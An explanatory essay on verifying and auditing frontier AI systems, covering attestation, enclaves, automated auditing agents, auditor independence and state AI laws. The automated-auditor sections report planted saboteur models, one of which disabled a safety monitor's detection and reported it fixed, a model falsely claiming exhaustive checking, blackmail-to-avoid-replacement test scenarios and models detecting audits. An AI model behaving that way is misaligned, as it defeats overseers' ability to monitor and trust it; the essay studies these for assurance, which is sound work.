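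Model updates can have large effects on a system's behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version within days. It said that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. A buyer who had approved GPT-4o in March was using a noticeably different system under the same name by the end of April.

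A routing fault can also change the answers users get. In August 2025, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. The company later said that the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. While the rate was 0.8%, an outsider who sent 100 independent test requests would have had a 45% chance of missing the fault altogether:

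0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

### Keeping a result valid

Suppose a hospital has approved software that summarises patient notes. The assessor's report should state the conditions the approval depends on, including the model version, the safety settings and how staff access the software. It should also name the events that void the approval, such as a new model, a disabled filter, a new tool or a serious incident. Somebody has to watch for those events and reassess whatever they affect. A new filter may require repeating only the safeguard tests, while a new model probably requires repeating the whole assessment.

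Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of checks to how fast things change:

| What a claim depends on | When to check it |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security arrangements | Every six to twelve months |
| Training runs, releases, incidents | After each one |
| Settings, the behaviour of the public service, patterns of use | Continuously, with software that raises an alert |

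They also want certificates to be suspended automatically after a material change until somebody has reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation that no longer meets the requirements because of a change must apply to amend its approval. But there is no agreement yet on how large a change to an AI system must be to count as material. A definition that includes small changes would suspend certificates for trivial fixes, while a looser one could have let the GPT-4o update through without review.

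The developer knows about most changes first, so a buyer should have a contract that requires the developer to give notice of them. Without notice, outsiders have to infer changes from the system's answers. Existing techniques may detect large changes to a model's weights this way, but Brundage and colleagues report that the limits of these techniques are poorly understood and that there has been little research on detecting changes to prompts or filters.

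In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) compared 13 audit and assurance frameworks and found that they lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that AI agents require. Their alternative adapts a practice from cybersecurity, where software constantly checks whether protections are working. The framework breaks each claim into smaller ones that software can mark as passed or failed, so a failed filter, for instance, would invalidate the claim that depends on it. They illustrated the method by applying Australian government guardrails to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and rated their framework "posture-ready" on a benchmark they had designed. Such a system would detect a filter that had stopped working, but not a fault like GPT-4o's flattery if nobody had written a check for it.

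### What incident reports can show

Incident reports can reveal faults that no check was designed to find. A single well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible and may show which assumption in the safety argument was wrong. An assessor needs the report to identify the system's version, settings and active safeguards, and to describe what the system did as well as the harm. Much of this information is in the developer's logs.

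Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend heavily on news coverage, so they probably contain many dramatic failures of well-known products and few cases where the victim never learned that AI was involved. Incidents inside companies rarely appear unless the company discloses them. A legal duty to report would help, but only with incidents the company has noticed. Anthropic, for example, missed one of the four break-ins described earlier when it first searched its test transcripts.

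Incident counts are also a poor measure of safety, because databases seldom record how much people use each system. If reports about a product double while its use triples, the rate of reported incidents has fallen by a third. An absence of reports may mean little too. Suppose that each incident has a 5% chance of reaching a database. A system that has caused 20 incidents then has a 36% chance of a clean record:

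0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Assessors can still use these databases to find failures worth testing for, and to check whether a list of risks has obvious gaps.

### Proving which system is running

The simplest technical check is a signed record of the system's files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, or fingerprint. Changing even one of a model's weights produces a different fingerprint. During an assessment, the developer can fingerprint the weights, the system prompt and the filters, and sign the list. An auditor can later fingerprint the current files and compare the results with that list. A match proves that the files are the same, but not that the system customers use is running them.

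Hardware attestation addresses this by having a chip sign a report of the software it runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. When the machine starts, each layer of software computes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control, and the chip signs the fingerprints. The signed report must include a random number supplied by the user, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The user then compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. To establish the expected fingerprints, somebody has to rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical file.

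Commercial services have started to offer this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the system prompt and the software that runs them. An assessor who had tested those versions could give customers the matching fingerprints so they could check that they were getting the same system.

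A secure enclave combines attestation with encrypted memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read what is inside. This allows a developer and an assessor to run a test without the developer revealing the model or the assessor revealing the questions. Each party inspects and approves the code, sends its secrets to the enclave, and receives only the agreed results.

The non-profit OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). They used only small, non-production stand-ins: GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took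 only 71 seconds of that.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a proprietary model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model that ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The assessors were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used questions that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

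The pilot fell short of the full design in several ways. The assessors could not inspect all of the code because Google could not run Gemini using only open-source components. AVERI knew and accepted this limitation. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test, so the assessors had to trust it more than the full design would require.

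The pilot also did not show that customers were using the copy in the enclave. To show that, Google would have to run its public service on attested hardware too, and the fingerprints would have to match. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), an earlier demonstration of a private chat service, had a similar weakness. It encrypted everything on an H100 but ran on closed-source Azure software, so users still had to trust Microsoft.

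Enclaves are fast enough for ordinary use. Both pilot reports cite a slowdown of less than 5%, though neither pilot measured it. Model size is a bigger problem. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 chips like the one in the Gemini pilot. The chips have to exchange data, and according to the 2024 report, the timing of their messages could leak information about the model.

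Enclaves also depend on the chip's keys remaining secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted keys from Intel and AMD enclaves and could forge attestation reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is difficult for a remote hacker but not for the data centre's owner.

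Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data or relying on trusted chips. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model, then supplies an answer along with a mathematical proof that the fingerprinted model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

These proofs are still slow to produce. A 2025 system called zkGPT needed just under 25 seconds to prove one run of GPT-2. In 2024, zkLLM reported just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 300,000 answers would take one machine about eight and a half years. A developer could prove a random sample instead, as long as it couldn't predict which answers the auditor would choose. But the proofs wouldn't cover any other models the company was running.

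### What treaty-grade checks still lack

Two governments that distrust each other would need to know about those other models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4, the level of assurance meant for such cases, to be infeasible. The enclave pilots don't show that it is feasible, because they were tests between organisations that wanted to cooperate.

The hardest part is accounting for every chip. Attestation can show what software a chip is running, but it can't reveal a secret data centre elsewhere. Inspectors would need a reliable count of the chips a country has and a way to verify what each one has been used for. Researchers are working on "proof of training", which would show how a developer used its computing power, but it isn't ready for the largest models. Inspectors would also have to rule out tampering in the chip supply chain. And a treaty has to guard against the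 data centre's owner, who is best placed to carry out an attack like TEE.fail.

A device that monitors a data centre could also leak its secrets or give outsiders a way in. One proposal is to use a data diode, which physically allows information to flow in only one direction, to send out a small, pre-agreed signal that the centre is still running an approved model. Another is to station inspectors permanently on site, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. Inspectors could start sooner, but they might not notice a brief change to software or a theft of the weights.

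### Automated auditors

A buyer with proof that a system has changed still doesn't know whether the new version is safe. Somebody has to test it, and developers increasingly use AI agents for this. Anthropic released one of the best-known tools, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes what to investigate, such as whether a model would resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced. An "auditor" model then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A "judge" model scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults.

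The second version, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), has 181 scenarios. Anthropic ran each one with two auditor models, and three judges from different companies scored every transcript, producing 1,086 scores per model tested. The company has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer.

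Researchers measure these agents' accuracy by testing them on models with planted faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with the AI investigator in *AuditBench*. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* covers three early agents from Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) set up a further test by training three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixing them with two harmless ones.

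| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find a model's hidden goal | 13% of attempts; 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Build a test that separates models with a planted behaviour from those without it | 88% of attempts |
| Bring out ten planted behaviours in conversation | 7 of 10 |
| Identify three saboteurs among five models (Treutlein and colleagues) | 1 of 3 for the agent alone; 3 of 3 with a human |

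The saboteurs did not try to hide. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem fixed. The agent almost always flagged such behaviour when scoring individual transcripts, but its overall summary missed two of the saboteurs because thousands of other results diluted the evidence. If 20 transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.08. The human auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours by reading the worst transcripts. Anyone who commissions an automated audit should therefore ask who read the worst cases, and give less weight to the average.

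### The risks of using AI to assess AI

A confident false claim can fool an AI judge. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a model whose output said it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime, when the number was 23² × 1,867. A human expert found the error by doing the arithmetic, but the AI auditor accepted the claim without checking it.

Judges may also favour their own solutions. In the same study, GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions as suspect and 41.9% of other models' solutions. The difference may be bias, or its solutions may have been better. GPT-5.2 still flagged its own solutions more often than two other AI auditors did (21.6%). Using judges from several companies makes favouritism easier to spot, but it doesn't help with mistakes they all make.

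The obvious way to check an AI judge is to compare it with a person, but many such comparisons are small. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares three AI judges with a human on ten audits each. One judge agreed with the human on seven of its ten, and the paper attributes the disagreement to the human misreading the scoring rules. Even perfect agreement on ten audits would be consistent with a true disagreement rate as high as 26%.

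Models can also recognise most automated audits. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one from Petri and one real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the Petri transcript 10% of the time and Opus 4.8 picked it 2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These figures rose to 26% and 7% when the auditor drafted several versions of each step, improved them using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and kept the most convincing.

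The more realistic audits also revealed different faults. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests but went along with harm that was part of routine work. However, the researchers found more worrying behaviour when they used a similar amount of computing on longer ordinary audits. An assessor with a limited budget has to choose between finding more faults and being more confident that a clean result is genuine.

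Another approach is to run the audit inside the software that customers use. Anthropic found that giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the realism score from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios about cheating on tasks. In very high-stakes scenarios, though, the task revealed that it was a test. A Petri add-on called Dish runs the model in its real coding software, but Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* says that the auditor still invents most of the tools' results.

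### Can assessment keep pace?

Automated auditors make it practical to test every update. An assessor can run the same scenarios on the old and new versions and investigate any difference. Petri suits this use because its scores are more meaningful as comparisons than as absolute measures. The process also takes little human time. If an audit produces 2,000 transcripts and somebody spends five minutes on each of the worst 100, the reading takes about eight hours.

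But the assessor also needs to know how many faults the auditor would miss in the new version, and older accuracy figures may not apply. A more capable model may hide its faults better, and a new auditor model may miss different faults. Measuring accuracy again means planting new faults and running another blind trial. Assessors can repeat an audit within a day of each release, but they won't know how far to trust an audit that finds no faults unless they can repeat these trials almost as quickly.

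## Keeping assessors independent and competent

Repeated audits and blind trials cost money, and the AI company being assessed often chooses who does them. An assessor's independence depends on who chooses and pays it, controls its access to evidence, and decides what it may publish. A developer with these powers can influence the result without asking the assessor to lie.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a serious flaw and that any honest assessor has a 30% chance of missing it. If the developer has to publish the first report it commissions, the chance of a clean report is 30%. If it can quietly commission five independent reports and publish only the most favourable, the chance is 83%:

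1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Payment can weaken assessors' independence over time, since those who hope for next year's contract have a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt. Refusing fees doesn't fully solve this, because the developer can still withhold its next model from an assessor whose last report embarrassed it.

### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence that these arrangements matter comes from audits of industrial pollution in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

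Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. Still, some auditors would supply a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), which was less than it cost to take and analyse the samples.

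Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the work. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

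- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these back-checks showed them to be.

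The researchers sent the same agencies to a random sample of the other plants to find out how honest the ordinary audits were. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably drew less suspicion than very low ones would have. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not from hiring more honest auditors.

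About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Better audits of AI developers might have less effect where nobody can penalise a bad result.

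The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. They have some evidence that the accuracy payments helped, but it doesn't come from random assignment. A government that copied only the central pool could not count on the same results. Pollution is also easier to check than AI risk. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later or repeat an AI benchmark, but it can't check as directly whether a developer's overall risk is "low".

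### Lessons from finance

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed that an auditor may stand to lose more than its audit fee. Enron had hidden debts from its investors, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. A buyer should therefore ask about all the business between an assessor and a developer. For example, Anthropic has engaged Accenture, a consultancy that began as Andersen's consulting arm, as an outside evaluator. The two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to business customers.

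After Enron, the US Congress created an independent board to oversee the auditors of public companies. The board decides who can perform audits, inspects samples of completed audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. Its inspections can uncover poor work even by a firm with excellent credentials. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. AI assessors have no comparable overseer, and Brundage and colleagues list credible oversight of auditors among the main things the field still needs.

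Credit ratings provide evidence that an assessor's bias can grow with the amount of future business at stake. Most rating agencies charge the company whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement requiring that agencies be paid upfront, so that their fees would not depend on whether the client liked the rating. An AI assessor could ask for the same terms, though it could still hope for another contract.

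### What METR agreed to

METR depends on donations, so it avoids some of these problems. It still gets free access and tokens from developers, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It also needs their cooperation. METR was unusually open about how this affected its 2026 pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI:

- A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
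- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which required METR to submit some reports for approval. METR stood by its conclusions but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

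Silent withdrawal is the most serious weakness because readers know which four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and left when the findings looked bad. The option to leave can also discourage criticism, even if no company threatens to use it. METR said that its need for good working relationships influenced both the silent-exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. An assessor could address much of this by naming participants at the start and announcing any withdrawal, even without giving the reason.

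### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check that the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

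Permanent access would help evaluators catch problems that a short visit misses, such as a fault that arises halfway through training. But it would also put them in daily contact with the people they assess. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks "really become part of the company" and find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends.

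Duflo and colleagues cite research on accountants suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however honest they are. The Gujarat trial shows that better incentives can overcome some kinds of bias, but its auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Nobody has run a similar trial on assessors who work at a company every day.

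Some of these ties existed before METR moved in. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but readers can't tell from the disclosure how much to discount a particular judgement.

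Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had cited the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Bank supervisors have legal powers, so a bank can't send them away after a bad report. Even so, a 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the New York Fed's staff were too deferential to the banks they supervised. Legal authority would make METR harder to remove, but its staff could still become too deferential to Anthropic.

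Amodei's proposal also left Anthropic some control over publication. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Chiodo rejected any such right, as noted in the section on access. Edwards told Krywko that redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The distinction is hard to enforce because the same information can be both embarrassing and commercially valuable.

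Anthropic has since given up some of that control. For the review that METR published on 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. By November, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. METR used this freedom to include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss in its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

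The heavy redactions in that study support part of Edwards's warning, because Anthropic's stated reason for them was commercial. But under the older terms, Anthropic could have blocked the study entirely. Letting someone outside the company rule on disputed redactions would be a further improvement.

Another objection is to the company's role in designing the scheme. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, or it could only require what Anthropic already does.

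### Who is able to do the work

An independent assessor is of little use if it is not competent. Anthropic says evaluators should understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, hold no shares in the company they assess, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Brundage and colleagues would require assessors to have expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. They suggest that assessors subcontract or form consortia, because few organisations have all four kinds of expertise.

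Nobody knows how many people qualify, because there is no licence or agreed examination for frontier AI assessors. An examination would also be hard to write because, as Cotra points out, researchers have not agreed on how to test whether a more capable AI system would try to escape human control. A candidate could master the current tests without knowing whether they work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. The blind trials discussed in earlier sections would measure ability more directly than a certificate, by showing how many planted flaws an assessor finds and how many sound systems it wrongly flags.

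Qualified assessors are in short supply, and a rough calculation suggests how many are needed. METR has six people working inside Anthropic. Teams of that size at five developers would need 30 specialists, or 60 if a second team checked each one's work. Anyone qualified for these jobs could probably earn more at a developer. Funding is also limited. In late 2025, METR said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model but a lot to raise from donors.

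Assessors also have to protect what they learn. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation has to keep both sides' secrets safe, because evaluators hold private test questions as well as confidential information about developers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to get internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A developer has good reason to ask about an assessor's security before granting access.

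People who know frontier models well have often learned about them by working at a developer. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who founded the auditing non-profit AVERI, both used to work at OpenAI. Such experience helps assessors know what to ask for, but it can also leave them with friends, habits of thought or shares from the old job. Moves from assessor to developer may be a bigger problem, because an assessor who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it.

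Researchers not hired by a developer are free of most of these ties, but they have less protection. Companies' terms of service often forbid the attacks that safety tests require, so a researcher may lose an account or face a legal threat. In March 2024, hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to ban or sue people who test their products in good faith. Later that year, US copyright officials declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from a ban on getting around digital locks, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' own rules rather than the ban. A safe harbour would have to exclude people who only pretend to do research, and it wouldn't let anyone see inside a company. But it would produce some evidence from people the developer did not select.

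### Other ways to choose and pay assessors

A central fund would separate the assessor's income from any one client. Each developer could pay a levy into the fund, and an independent body would hire the assessors. If the five leading developers each needed $5 million of assessment a year, the fund would need $25 million a year. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of them work for assessors that would benefit from more demand, so their position is not entirely neutral.

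Whoever runs the fund can reward and punish assessors, so industry control would recreate the conflict of interest. If contributions are voluntary, a large contributor can also pressure the fund by threatening to leave. Donor funding avoids a levy but can bring other conflicts. For example, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, were both early investors in Anthropic.

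Assigning assessors at random would stop developers from picking a lenient one, but it requires several assessors who can do the same job. If only four are qualified and the developer can reject three for conflicts of interest, it has effectively chosen the fourth. A regulator could limit the number of objections and make the developer publish its reasons. It could also assign specialists at random within a field such as cybersecurity, so that a biology expert isn't assigned to test a company's network.

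Cooling-off periods, which bar people from moving directly between a developer and its assessor, address conflicts of interest that come from jobs, but not those that come from fees or friendships. In US financial auditing, a firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. A broad ban would exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models, while a rule that applied only to a person's former employer would exclude fewer.

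Government assessors don't need a developer's fees, and a law can give them access that a company can't withdraw. Without such a law, they depend on the company's cooperation, as other assessors do. They also answer to ministers, who may want to attract AI investment or avoid a quarrel with an important company. Public employment doesn't guarantee careful work either. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute ran the hacking tests in which AI agents attacked real people and organisations.

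Insurers have the most direct financial reason to assess risks accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate them. But they care only about losses they have insured. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, a disaster that costs $100 billion is no worse for the insurer than one that costs $100 million. An insurer may therefore examine frequent, moderate losses carefully but have little reason to spend more on preventing a catastrophe. Insurers also compete for customers, and might relax their requirements to win a large developer's business.

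Back-checks could start without settling who should choose or pay the main assessor. An independent body would repeat a random sample of each assessor's tests and publish any large differences. If it checked 20% of audits at random, an assessor who falsified five would have a 67% chance that it would check at least one of them:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A second team re-examining an audit would need the same version of the model as the original assessors and similar access, so the developer would have to keep old versions available. The team should also check some audits that reached unfavourable conclusions. If it re-examined only favourable ones, assessors could avoid scrutiny by exaggerating risks.

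## Writing assessment into law

Almost every outside assessment of a frontier developer so far has depended on the developer's consent. A law can require assessment, but that may achieve little if the requirement is vague, if nobody checks compliance, or if disobeying costs less than obeying. The main laws differ on all three points.

| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty | Start |
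|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | State officials, mostly from what developers send them | The public sees frameworks and model reports; the state also sees incident reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | A new state office | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
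| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly audit | An auditor the developer hires | The public and the state see a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register | A state agency | The auditor's client | Removal from the register and referral to prosecutors | January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Assess and reduce serious risks | The European Commission | Mainly the Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
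| New York City's hiring law | Yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools | An independent auditor | The public sees a summary | $1,500 per violation | July 2023 |

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, compare the three state laws on frontier AI. All three define a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that manages 400 trillion operations a second would take about 69 million hours to do that many:

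10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

That would take 100,000 chips 29 days. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws also cover only catastrophic risk, which California and Illinois define as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Levi and colleagues give New York's threshold as 100 people. The laws would not cover a biased hiring model or a chatbot that encourages self-harm, even if it affected many people in separate incidents.

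### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. Companies and the public can report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and companies have 15 days to do so (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so a buyer can't use that law to obtain them.

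Each developer writes its own framework, which the state then enforces. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine of up to $1 million for a developer that fails to comply with its framework, and only the Attorney General can sue. This gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily, but it also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A court can tell whether a company broke a promise to test every model for bioweapon abilities before any employee uses it, but would find it much harder to tell whether a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate".

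SB 53 does not require an audit. Officials can compare a developer's documents with one another and with what whistleblowers tell them, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. But if a developer misread its own test results in good faith, as Anthropic did when it miscounted its staff survey, its filings would repeat the mistake.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists third-party review of the safety plan among its original requirements, but the final version has no annual audit. The legislature had also approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments reduced the penalties and brought the law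 closer to California's.

New York's final RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in two respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, not 15 days. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point out that the act also gives rule-making power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining reluctant companies. The new office could also update detailed requirements without waiting for a new law.

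### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the only state to require an independent audit of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework starts on 1 January 2028. The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these rules:

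- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts on the safety of frontier models.
- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The developer must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, but can restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read them on its premises.
- The report must cover any material deviations from the law, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest.
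- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The auditor has to judge whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, not whether its models are safe. A developer with a weak framework could follow it faithfully and get an excellent report. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model or interview anyone, but an auditor could argue that both are necessary. The act limits the audit to its section on frameworks and transparency, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations in general. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would examine it only indirectly, through the developer's written procedures for handling incidents.

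The state may not see much more of the report than the public does. The developer sends officials the redacted version, and the clause that lets them ask for access to the report also allows redactions. But a different clause exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to have one. A court or a regulation may have to settle whether they get one. Until then, a developer could redact a trade secret that also causes a safety problem, and the people with the power to act might not learn of it.

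The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there. Illinois did not adopt random assignment, a central fund or back-checks.

The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and the low end of what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore save as much as it was fined. Later violations can cost $3 million each, and openly defying the law would attract bad publicity, so a well-known developer probably wouldn't be tempted to skip audits. But the fine gives developers little reason to pay for a more thorough audit than the law demands.

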